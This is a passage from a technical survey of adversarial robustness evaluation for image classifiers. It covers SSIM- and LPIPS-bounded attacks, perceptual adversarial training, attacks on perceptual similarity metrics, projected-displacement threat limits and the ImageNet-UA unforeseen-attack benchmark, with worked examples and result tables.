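The weights therefore grow until quality matters enough. An outer loop searches for the constant c, which sets the importance of fooling the network relative to quality. It raises c when the attack fails, lowers it when the attack succeeds, and keeps the successful image with the best quality. The attack can still end on an image that violates the limits.

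A basic version of the attack starts from the unaltered image. Another starts from the result of the elastic-net attack, an older method that has no fixed perturbation size and solves:

minimise ℓ(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The L_1 term favours changing few pixels, and the squared L_2 term discourages large changes. Hameed and György set β to 0.01. The SSIM attack starts from the resulting image, which already fools the network, and then has to improve the image's quality.

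### What the SSIM attacks achieved

On MNIST, they tested a small network adversarially trained at an L_infinity size of 0.3. PGD at that size fooled it on 7% of the digits, while the elastic-net attack and both SSIM attacks succeeded on all or almost all digits. When they required an SSIM of at least 0.8, all three still succeeded more than 80% of the time. At higher SSIM limits, the SSIM attack with the elastic-net start did best, and the elastic-net attack did somewhat better than the basic SSIM attack.

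The worst images differed more. One digit 3 shows how little the norms convey:

| Attack | L_1 | L_2 | L_infinity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 10.95 | 2.69 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| SSIM, started from elastic net | 10.88 | 2.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The two images are almost equally far from the original in all three norms, but the elastic-net attack has nearly destroyed the digit, while the other image is still easy to read as a 3.

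Attacking the CIFAR-10 networks took a lot of computation, so Hameed and György used 1,000 test images. With no requirement on the final SSIM, both SSIM attacks reached 100% success against all three defences. Hameed and György were surprised that the elastic-net attack did not reach 100% against Madry and Free. Since an unlimited attack should always reach 100%, the elastic-net attack was not working properly on those two networks, at least with these settings.

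They concluded from example images that an SSIM of about 0.7 is enough to keep the class recognisable. Against Feature scattering, 4.5% of the elastic-net attack's successes fell below that threshold, compared with 0.65% of the SSIM attack's. With about 900 successes each, that is roughly 40 images against 6. The difference grows with stricter limits. At an SSIM of 0.8, the SSIM attack succeeded about 10 points more often than the elastic-net attack. At 0.9, it succeeded 20 points more often, or almost 30% in relative terms, which implies success rates of about 90% for the SSIM attack and 70% for the elastic-net attack. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on such a gap is only 3 or 4 points, too small to explain either gain.

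People can see the change in some images even when SSIM is high. Hameed and György found visible alterations in images that scored at least 0.95. This matters more for an attacker who has to avoid notice than for robust accuracy.

### Separating attack strength from the size limit

Their main conclusion is that L_p tests understate how easily high-quality images break these defences. The evidence supports this well for Madry, but the weak PGD test accounts for much of the effect for Feature scattering.

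The attacks differ greatly in effort. The elastic-net and SSIM attacks ran nine rounds of 1,000 iterations, which is 450 times as many as the 20 steps of PGD. A comparison between 70.81% accuracy under PGD and almost none under the SSIM attack therefore changes the threat model and the effort at once. AutoAttack allows a rough separation, because it uses a strong search but stays within 8/255:

| Defence | PGD accuracy at 8/255 | Lost to a better search in the same ball | Left for larger changes to explain |
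|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 45.9% | 1.8 points | at most 44.0 points |
| Free | 47.0% | 5.6 points | at most 41.5 points |
| Feature scattering | 70.8% | 34.2 points | at most 36.6 points |

The last column gives upper bounds, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images within the L_infinity limit. For Madry, nearly all of the drop comes from changes that this limit excluded. For Feature scattering, about half of the drop comes from the weakness of PGD.

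A tester can check whether PGD missed any adversarial images by measuring the L_infinity size of every change that the SSIM attack makes. If the SSIM attack succeeds with a change of at most 8/255 to an image on which PGD failed, then PGD missed an adversarial image within the bound. Successes with larger changes are evidence that the threat model leaves out some adversarial images, provided that people still agree with the images' labels.

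### Why a ranking needs a stated image quality

The 100% success rates say nothing about which defence is best. With no limit, the attacker can always turn a cat into a dog, and any classifier that recognises both will change its answer. One remedy that Carlini and colleagues suggest is to count every success beyond a stated distance as a failure. With SSIM, the equivalent is accuracy at a stated quality q:

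accuracy at q = share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that no attack with SSIM ≥ q turns into an error

To compute it, record the highest SSIM at which any attack fooled the model on each image, and count the images for which that value is below q. Suppose two hypothetical defences get all five of their test images right before the attack, and that these are the highest values:

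| Defence | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

At q = 0.95, A is 80% accurate and B is 60% accurate. At q = 0.9, both are 60% accurate. At q = 0.8, A falls to zero and B to 40%. Without a limit, both fall to zero. The ranking can depend on the quality limit, as it can on perturbation size, so accuracy is worth reporting across the whole range of limits.

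A limit can also be too loose to be useful. At an SSIM of 0.7, the SSIM attack left Feature scattering with less than 1% accuracy, and Hameed and György report that a limit of 0.7 barely reduced the attacks' success in general. If all three defences have close to zero accuracy at that limit, their order means little. Comparing them requires stricter limits, such as 0.9 or 0.95, and more than 1,000 images if the differences are small.

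A weak attack can still make a defence look more robust than it is when SSIM sets the limit. At an SSIM limit of 0.9, Feature scattering would appear to keep about 30% accuracy under the elastic-net attack but about 10% under the SSIM attack. Every defence in a comparison therefore needs testing with the strongest attack available at that limit, with the same checks on losses, step counts and random searches as in an L_p test.

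The limit also needs checking against human labels. The threshold of 0.7 was chosen by looking at examples, and Sharif and colleagues found two pictures of different animals with an SSIM of 0.89. An attack that turned one picture into the other would pass a limit of 0.7, or even 0.85, and if the network correctly identified the new animal, the test would count that as an error.

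## Limiting attacks by a learned perceptual distance

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) replaces SSIM's fixed formula with a comparison of a neural network's internal activations. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS and found that it matches human judgements of similarity better than SSIM does. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) then used LPIPS to limit attacks on classifiers. Under these attacks, the ranking of defences was nearly the reverse of their ranking under L_infinity attacks.

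### From activations to a distance

Each layer of an image network covers the picture with a grid, H positions high and W wide, and computes a list of activations at every position. Each entry in the list, called a channel, measures how strongly one learned feature is present there. LPIPS compares two images in five steps:

1. Run both images through the same trained network and record the activations at several layers.
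2. Scale the list at each position to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's scaled list from the other's, and multiply each channel of the difference by a weight.
4. Take the squared length of the result.
5. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

With ŷ for the scaled activations, w for the weights, and ⊙ for multiplication channel by channel:

d(x, x′) = Σ over layers l of (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σ over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ(x) − ŷₗ(x′))‖²

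As an example, suppose a single layer has two positions, two channels and weights of 1. At the first position, the activations are (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the altered one. Scaling them to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared length of their difference is 0.08. At the second position, the activations are (5, 0) and (10, 0), which both scale to (1, 0), so the difference is zero. The distance is the average over the two positions, d = 0.04. Multiplying all the activations at a position by the same positive factor therefore adds nothing to the distance, but changing their proportions increases it.

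Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements to fit the weights. In most of them, a person saw a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. Even without fitted weights, distances from AlexNet, a small network from 2012, matched people's choices 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for L_2 and 63.1% for SSIM. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, so AlexNet's score was about halfway between L_2's and the human one.

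Fitting the weights usually raised agreement a little further. Retraining the whole network on the judgements raised agreement on the kinds of distortion it had trained on, but lowered agreement on the output of real image-processing programs. A distance can therefore overfit the distortions used to build it, which matters when an attacker can invent new ones.

### The neural perceptual threat model

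Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the fitted weights and take the square root of the sum, so the distance in the example becomes 0.2. If φ(x) is the long list of all scaled activations, each divided by the square root of its layer's number of positions, then:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The neural perceptual threat model allows every image x̃ whose learned perceptual distance from the original image x, d(x, x̃), is at most ε. It is meant to approximate the set of changes that people cannot see, so it leaves out some attacks that preserve the true label, such as putting a conspicuous sticker on an object.

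This set is harder to search than an L_p ball because its shape depends on a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that try to make the classifier score some wrong label higher than the right one.

The first is perceptual PGD. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let J be the matrix that gives the change in every entry of φ for a small change in each pixel. For a step of LPIPS length η, the attack looks for the δ that raises the loss most:

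maximise gᵀδ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

The solution is:

δ = η · (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖₂

Suppose an image has two pixels that affect the loss equally, so g = (1, 1), but the activations respond twice as strongly to the first pixel as to the second. Then JᵀJ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the step is proportional to (1/4, 1). The attack changes the second pixel four times as much because changing it adds less to the distance. For real images, J is too large to invert, so the attack approximates the solution with five rounds of a standard method for linear equations. After each step, it pulls the image back inside the limit if necessary.

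The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) turns the limit into a penalty, as the SSIM attack does:

maximise loss(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Add faint random noise to the original image and set λ to 0.01.
2. Follow the gradient of the penalised loss, with steps that shrink from ε to ε/10 in LPIPS distance.
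3. If the image ends up outside the limit, multiply λ by 10.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 five times in all.
5. If the image is still outside, pull it back.

Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded when the classifier under attack also measures the distance, and externally bounded when a separate network does. In their main tests, they always measure the distance with AlexNet so that the same limit applies to every defence.

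Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS limit in place of the L_p ball. It generates the training images with a faster version of LPA that raises λ from 1 to 10 in a single run. This version skips the final correction, so some training images exceed the limit. PAT-self measures distances with the network being trained, so the distance changes during training. PAT-AlexNet uses a fixed AlexNet. Training PAT-self on CIFAR-10 took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

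### What people noticed

To check the threat model, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 annotations of 2,800 image pairs from online workers. Each pair was a photograph from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and an attacked version of that photograph. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then answered "same" or "different". Zhang and colleagues had used the same timing. When the two images were identical, participants answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

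The study covered seven attacks at three sizes each. Besides L_infinity, L_2 and the two perceptual attacks, it included StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly; ReColorAdv, which remaps the colours of the whole picture; and an attack on the frequency components used in JPEG compression. The table gives the share of "different" answers, with the attack's size in brackets. The last column is a straight-line interpolation from those results.

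| Attack | Small | Medium | Large | Size for 20% "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) | 5.3/255 |
| L_2 | 8% (2.4) | 12% (4.7) | 51% (9.4) | 5.7 |
| JPEG | 6% (0.0625) | 16% (0.125) | 51% (0.25) | 0.14 |
| StAdv | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) | 0.058 |
| ReColorAdv | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) | 0.036 |
| Perceptual PGD | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) | 0.84 |
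| LPA | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) | 0.37 |

A practical way to set comparable limits for attacks that have no common unit is to choose a visibility, such as 20%, and read off the size for each attack. Laidlaw and colleagues used the medium sizes for their ImageNet-100 tests, but these sizes match only roughly in visibility. People noticed the medium ReColorAdv change 42% of the time, about as often as the large L_infinity change.

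LPA is still very strong when its visibility is closer to that of the L_2 attack. At a limit of 0.25, people noticed LPA 14% of the time, and it fooled a PAT network on 76.5% of images. People noticed the medium L_2 attack 12% of the time, and it fooled a network trained against L_2 changes on 59.0% of images.

An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated with its visibility at r = 0.94. LPIPS from other networks correlated less strongly, but even an untrained network did better than L_2. The correlation compares averages over many images, so it does not show that LPIPS predicts which individual pictures look altered. Attacks held to the same LPIPS limit can also differ in visibility. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA 27% of the time and perceptual PGD 9% of the time. These rates do not show whether the attacks changed the correct label, because participants were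 not naming the object.

### How the CIFAR-10 ranking changes

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested defences on CIFAR-10, all using the ResNet-50 architecture. They ran AutoAttack with limits of 8/255 for L_infinity and 1 for L_2, twice the leaderboard's L_2 limit. The union column gives the share of images on which a network withstood all four of the L_infinity, L_2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks. The last two columns limit attacks to an AlexNet distance of 0.5.

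| Training | Clean | L_infinity | L_2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | Perceptual PGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, L_infinity | 84.9% | 52.5% | 23.3% | 9.2% | 60.6% | 4.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L_infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L_2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1% | 36.8% | 43.4% | 28.4% | 63.1% | 21.2% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
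| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 26.6% | 9.8% |
| All four attacks, worst case | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 8.6% | 1.1% |

TRADES leads PAT-AlexNet by 23.8 points under L_infinity but trails it by 23.2 under the union. Both results can be correct, because the L_infinity ranking applies to an attacker who can only make faint changes to colour values, while the union ranking applies to one who can pick whichever of the four attacks works best on each image.

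PAT-AlexNet's accuracy on unaltered images is 13.3 percentage points lower than that of TRADES, so the choice of defence also depends on how often images are attacked. Suppose a share a of incoming images is attacked and the attacker can use all four methods. TRADES then labels 84.9(1 − a) + 4.6a percent of images correctly, and the same formula works for the other defences with their own accuracies. By this calculation, TRADES is the best of these three defences when a is below about 13%, PAT-self is best between 13% and 65%, and PAT-AlexNet is best above that.

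The union result also depends heavily on StAdv, which fools TRADES far more often than the other attacks do. Without StAdv, PAT-AlexNet would still have at least 27.8% accuracy and TRADES at most 23.3%, so PAT-AlexNet would still rank above TRADES. But the network trained against L_2 changes could have up to 39.5% and might rank first.

PAT beats networks trained specifically against StAdv or ReColorAdv. Under StAdv, the StAdv-trained network has an accuracy of 53.9%, compared with 64.5% for PAT-AlexNet. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that doubling the size of the StAdv attack in training raised the StAdv-trained network's accuracy to 76.1%, so PAT's advantage on this attack probably came from training on larger changes rather than from the perceptual distance.

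On ImageNet-100, where the union of attacks also includes the JPEG attack, PAT-self had 32.5% accuracy under the union, compared with 12.3% for L_2 training and 0.5% for L_infinity training. Its clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 75.3% for L_2 training and 81.7% for L_infinity training. The improvement in robustness therefore does not depend on CIFAR-10's small images.

### Low accuracy under the strongest attack

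PAT-AlexNet has the highest accuracy under LPA in the CIFAR-10 table, at 9.8%, but the attack still succeeds on about nine images out of ten. On ImageNet-100, the best network's accuracy under LPA was 2.4%. A defence with such low accuracy is of little use against an attacker who can run LPA, even if it ranks well above the others.

Accuracies this low also rank the defences poorly, as they do with a loose SSIM limit. Three of the seven defences keep 0.3% accuracy or less. Perceptual PGD gives higher accuracies at the same limit, but mostly because it is a weaker attack. PAT-self scores higher than manifold regularisation under Perceptual PGD (13.1% to 8.7%) but lower under LPA (2.1% to 9.1%). Comparing each defence's lower accuracy puts manifold regularisation ahead, by 8.7% to 2.1%.

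Lowering the limit would be more informative than weakening the attack. The human study supports a limit of 0.25 on ImageNet-100, where LPA is about as visible as most of the other attacks at medium size. Participants judged no CIFAR-10 images, so no human judgements directly support the limit of 0.5 used there.

### Choosing the network that measures distance

LPIPS values depend on the network used to compute them. For the same attacked CIFAR-10 images, AlexNet gave an average distance of 1.13 and a PAT-trained ResNet-50 gave 0.88. A limit of 0.5 is therefore stricter with AlexNet.

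Laidlaw and colleagues tried to correct for this on ImageNet-100, where AlexNet's distances are about twice as large. They attacked one PAT network with LPA, using a limit of 0.5 when measuring distance with AlexNet (the external test) and 0.25 when measuring it with the attacked network itself (the self-bounded test). Taking the better of two correction methods each time, the network's accuracy was 2.4% in the external test and 39.6% in the self-bounded test. The limits may admit different images, or the search may work less well in the self-bounded test. In either case, accuracies from the two tests are not comparable, so a ranking should use one external network throughout.

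One concern with using a fixed network is that a defence could fit the test. PAT-AlexNet trains against attacks limited by AlexNet distance, and the evaluation uses AlexNet too. Its lead over PAT-self on CIFAR-10 also comes partly from a larger training limit, 1.0 against 0.5. With a limit of 0.7, which Laidlaw and colleagues consider more comparable, PAT-AlexNet's union accuracy falls from 27.8% to 16.7%, below PAT-self's 21.9%.

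Still, training with the same distance as the test cannot explain the main result, because both versions of PAT do much better than L_p training against the union of attacks, none of which uses LPIPS. On ImageNet-100, PAT-self also beats PAT-AlexNet under the AlexNet-bounded LPA (2.4% versus 1.6%). The safest check is to train with one distance and test with attacks that do not use it.

Evaluations should also report the training limit, because small changes to it can have large effects. For PAT-self on CIFAR-10, lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced union accuracy from 21.9% to 4.9%. Adding the correction step that the fast attack leaves out reduced union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%.

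### Attacks on the distance itself

Like a norm, a distance computed by a neural network can be wrong on adversarial inputs. It may be large for an invisible change or small for an obvious one.

Ghildyal and Liu demonstrated the excessively large distances in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023). They selected 12,227 image triplets for which all human judges agreed which of two distorted pictures was closer to the original. They then altered the closer picture until the metric rated the other one as closer. The table covers only triplets on which the metric's ranking matched the judges' before the attack. PGD could change each colour value by at most about 4/255.

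| Metric | Judgements reversed by PGD | Judgements reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L_2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

DISTS is another distance based on a neural network, designed to tolerate small differences in texture. Before the attack, LPIPS agreed with people more often than L_2 or SSIM did, but PGD reversed its judgements more often than theirs. Some attacks on one distance also work on others. Ghildyal and Liu combined small pixel shifts with 20 steps of PGD to fool the version of LPIPS that uses the AlexNet network. The resulting images also reversed 43% of the correct judgements made by the VGG version of LPIPS and 26% of those made by SSIM.

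The threat model can still be useful despite these results. An attack needs only one image within the limit that fools the classifier, so excluding some invisible changes does no harm if others work. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPA succeeded on nearly all the ImageNet-100 images on which L_2 or StAdv attacks succeeded, and on others too. The excluded changes could matter more for a defence that resists LPA much better.

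The human study is the most relevant evidence on whether obvious changes can have small distances, because it included images that LPA had optimised against the distance. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed 27% of them in a direct comparison, so "imperceptible" is too strong, although most went unnoticed.

### Making the distance harder to fool

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, retrained LPIPS's channel weights on adversarial examples but left AlexNet unchanged. On one set of distortions, produced by neural networks, attacks of 8/255 on one of the distorted pictures lowered LPIPS's agreement with people from 83.5% to 70.0%, and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 75.2%. The improvement is modest, perhaps because AlexNet's activations are as easy to disturb as before.

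They also reran the perceptual attacks with R-LPIPS as the distance measure, keeping the numerical bound at 0.5. PAT-AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under perceptual PGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. They concluded that PAT is highly vulnerable to the new attacks.

That comparison is flawed because a limit of 0.5 may allow much larger changes under R-LPIPS than under LPIPS. The same paper reports that, for changes of up to 0.05 (about 13/255) per colour value, R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the changes in their example images as invisible, but they did no human study to match the two limits. The drop could therefore come from larger changes, a better distance, or both.

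A mathematical guarantee is also possible. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, began with DreamSim, a distance that combines three large image networks and fits them to human judgements. They trained a new network f to imitate DreamSim, using layers that cannot magnify a change:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

They also scale f's output to length 1 and define the distance as d(x, x′) = 1 − f(x)·f(x′). Changing one image by δ can then change the distance by at most ‖δ‖₂. For a person's choice between pictures x₀ and x₁, the metric's answer provably stays the same for any change to the reference picture x smaller than:

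R = |d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

If the two distances are 0.30 and 0.42 and the outputs for x₀ and x₁ are 0.4 apart, R is (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.4 = 0.3. The next table shows agreement with the human similarity judgements in the NIGHTS dataset when an attacker may change the reference picture by a given L_2 distance.

| Metric | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
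| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

LipSim is far harder to fool, but it agrees with people less often on unaltered pictures. Its provable agreement under attack is also lower than its measured agreement. For this version, provable agreement is 62.9% at an L_2 size of 36/255 (0.14) and 11.2% at 108/255 (0.42). A stricter training setting raised the 11.2% to 23.5% but lowered agreement on unaltered pictures to 82.9%. The guarantee only prevents small pixel changes from causing large jumps in distance. Two obviously different pictures could still have almost the same output, and they would then pass any limit.

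Newer work has largely removed the loss of agreement on unaltered pictures. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) retrained CLIP, a network that links images and text, so that its outputs stay close to the original ones under L_infinity attacks of 4/255. Without any training on human similarity judgements, one version's agreement on NIGHTS rose from 85.1% to 91.1% on unaltered pictures and from zero to 71.8% under attacks of that size.

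The same network did much worse on the collection that Zhang and colleagues built, where attacks reduced its agreement from 74.1% to 20.3%. That collection is arguably the more relevant test for limiting attacks on classifiers, because its noise, blur and compression resemble adversarial changes more than NIGHTS's differences in pose or object shape do.

A more cautious use of these distances is to describe images after an attack. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) measures LPIPS and DISTS for different versions of an L_1 attack, and includes a comparison on only the images where every version succeeds. It treats a lower value as less measured distortion, not as evidence that people cannot see the change.

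### Measuring movement towards another class

A limit can also be based on how far a change moves an image towards pictures with other labels, rather than on appearance. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) call this measure projected displacement in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. It needs labelled training images but no similarity judgements or pretrained network.

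For an image x, take a set of training images x′ from other classes, and let u = (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂ be the direction from x to x′. The threat of a change δ is:

threat(x, δ) = max over x′ of max(0, δ·u) / (β · ‖x′ − x‖₂)

The product δ·u is the length of the part of δ that points towards x′. Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 representative images per class and set β to 1/2, so a change that goes halfway to one of them has a threat of at least 1. Changes that point away from all of them have a threat of zero, whatever their size.

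The white bar that stands for a 1 shows how this differs from a norm. Suppose the only training image of another class is the 7 made by adding a stroke of 12 white pixels. The squared distance to the 7 is 12, and the threats are:

| Change | Part of the change along the stroke, δ·(x′ − x) | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Added stroke | 12 | 12 / (0.5 × 12) = 2 |
| Fade by 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 / 6 = 0.2 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0 | 0 |

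A limit of 1 allows the shift and the fade but excludes the stroke, which no L_p limit could do. With a full training set, the result would be less clear, because another digit may have white pixels where the shifted bar does.

An idealised version replaces β · ‖x′ − x‖₂ with the exact distance at which the true label changes in each direction. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, in this version, any image with a different label has a threat of at least 1, so a perfect classifier would also be perfectly robust to attacks with a threat below 1. The practical version relies only on sample images and does not have this guarantee.

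Its shape makes attacks easier to build. The allowed changes form a convex set, bounded by one flat surface per training image, so an attack can bring an image back within the limit by scaling the change down. An LPIPS limit has no such simple shape, so perceptual PGD needs approximations at every step.

Muthukumar and colleagues compared projected displacement with L_infinity and DreamSim on 150 kinds and strengths of image corruption, each applied to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. As examples of changes that alter the label, they used the difference between two pictures from different classes. Many harmless corruptions had L_infinity values as high as those of the label-changing differences. Projected displacement and DreamSim both separated most of the corruptions from these differences.

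The learned distance does make mistakes. In one example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all have an L_infinity size of 240/255. A threat limit of 1 would allow extreme noise (0.82) and a change in colour saturation (0.38), and exclude a change that produces a different class (3.16). But it would also exclude motion blur (1.30), although the researchers judge that the fruit is still recognisable.

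The opposite mistake, counting a change as safe when it alters what people see, is more worrying for robustness tests. Gaziv and colleagues made people see another animal with changes whose L_2 length was up to 30. Such a change has a threat of at most 30 / 65 = 0.46 towards a picture 130 away, the typical distance between unrelated ImageNet photographs. A limit of 1 would count it as safe unless a representative image is closer than 60. Replacing one whole photograph with another is much easier to detect.

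The measure can also be adapted to the task. One version counts only changes within an outline of the object. Altering only the background of a photograph gave a threat of 1.4 under the ordinary measure and zero under this version. Altering the object gave 0.68 and 1.78 respectively. Another version uses a hierarchy of classes to limit changes towards similar classes more strictly. A classifier then has less need to keep its answer when an image of one breed of dog starts to resemble another breed, but it still has to tell a dog from a fire engine.

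Muthukumar and colleagues re-tested six ImageNet defences from RobustBench, limiting both the L_infinity size and the threat to at most 16/255, or 0.063. A threat limit of 1 would have had almost no effect, because a change of 16/255 per colour value produces a threat of at most about 0.37 towards a picture at a distance of 130.

| Defence | L_infinity only | With the threat limit |
|---|---|---|
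| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Accuracy cannot fall when the attacker has fewer options. Only ViT-S-ConvStem and XCiT-L12 change places, and the versions with object outlines and class hierarchies give almost the same figures. Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack with the L_infinity limit alone, then adjusted the resulting images to fit within the threat limit. An image that fooled the network before this adjustment may not fool it afterwards, even if a different image inside both limits would. They acknowledge that attacks adapted to the threat limit often give lower accuracies, so XCiT-L12's four-point lead over ViT-S-ConvStem may disappear under such an attack.

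## Testing against many kinds of attack

Any single distance, learned or not, leaves out some attacks. A tester can instead run a set of attacks that alter images in different ways, for example by warping, recolouring or adding fog. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a test for ImageNet, called ImageNet-UA. The paper defines an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer does not know about and that leaves the image's true label unchanged.

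### Moving the limit from pixels to settings

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, who rewrote the paper and the benchmark in 2023, define each attack as a function A that takes an image x and a list of settings δ:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The attack then runs PGD on the settings. A norm and a perturbation size still apply, but they limit the strength of a warp or a snowfall instead of the change to each pixel.

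The elastic attack, for example, warps the picture:

1. Give every pixel a displacement of at most ε in each direction.
2. Smooth the displacements, so that neighbouring pixels move together.
3. Fill each pixel of the new image with the colour at the displaced position in the old one, blending the nearest pixels if the position falls between them.
4. Follow the gradient to adjust the displacements, and repeat.

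If a black pixel (0) has a white neighbour (1) on its right and the displacement is a quarter of a pixel to the right, the new value is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. A one-pixel shift is very large in most L_p norms but needs only a small ε here.

The JPEG attack changes the numbers that a JPEG file stores. It converts the colours, splits the picture into small patches and describes each patch as a sum of wave patterns. PGD then changes the strength of each wave by at most ε. The attack rounds the new strengths and converts them back into pixels. The fog attack takes a computer graphics algorithm for drawing random clouds and replaces its random choices with optimised ones. Other attacks optimise the brightness of individual snowflakes, the placement of a striped texture called Gabor noise, or the image's hue, saturation and brightness.

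A test with random fog and snow can rank networks in the opposite order from a test in which an attacker optimises the settings. With random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy on average over the 2023 attacks, compared with 43.2% for one trained against L_2 changes. With optimised settings, the ordinary network fell to 1.6% and the L_2-trained one to 13.9%. Trying many random settings is still a much weaker attack than optimising them. In another comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left 74.1% accuracy, while following the gradient left 7.2%.

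### Scoring against specially trained networks

An ε of 2 means something different for a warp and for a snowfall, so Kang and colleagues needed a common scale. They used the accuracy that a network can reach by training on the attack itself. For attack A at size ε, let ATA(A, ε) be the best accuracy under that attack of any network adversarially trained on A. A defence's score for one attack, its unforeseen attack robustness or UAR, is then:

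UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the defence's accuracies at six sizes) / (sum of ATA(A, ε) at the same six sizes)

For the JPEG attack, the six reference accuracies are 85.0%, 83.2%, 79.3%, 72.8%, 34.8% and 1.1%, for a total of 356.2. A hypothetical defence with accuracies of 80%, 74%, 60%, 35%, 5% and 0% has a total of 254, which is 71% of the reference total, so its UAR is 71. The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over six attacks (L_1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor).

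The reference networks also determine the sizes. The smallest is about the largest change that barely reduces a specially trained network's accuracy. The largest is the size at which such a network's accuracy drops below 25% or the images start to confuse people. The six sizes are the ones within that range whose reference accuracies came closest to those for L_infinity. The match is loose for some attacks. At the largest size, the reference accuracy is 12.9% for L_infinity and 64.7% for fog.

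Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, each against one of eight attacks (the six above plus L_2 and L_infinity). They then attacked each network with 200 steps of optimisation towards a random wrong label. The table gives some results from the paper's 2020 version.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR for L_infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L_infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
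| L_infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L_infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L_infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L_2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L_2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the perturbation size used in training from 4/255 to 16/255 improves the L_infinity score by 17 points but lowers the unforeseen score by almost 5. Someone who looked only at the L_infinity score would think the defence had improved overall.

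That reversal involves training at four times the leaderboard's ImageNet limit, which few defences do. Up to 4/255, both scores rise together, and between 4/255 and 8/255 the unforeseen score hardly changes. The comparison between norms is more relevant to ordinary practice. L_infinity training at 8/255 gives results 3 points higher than L_2 training at 9.4 on both clean accuracy and the L_infinity score, but 8.5 points lower on the unforeseen score.

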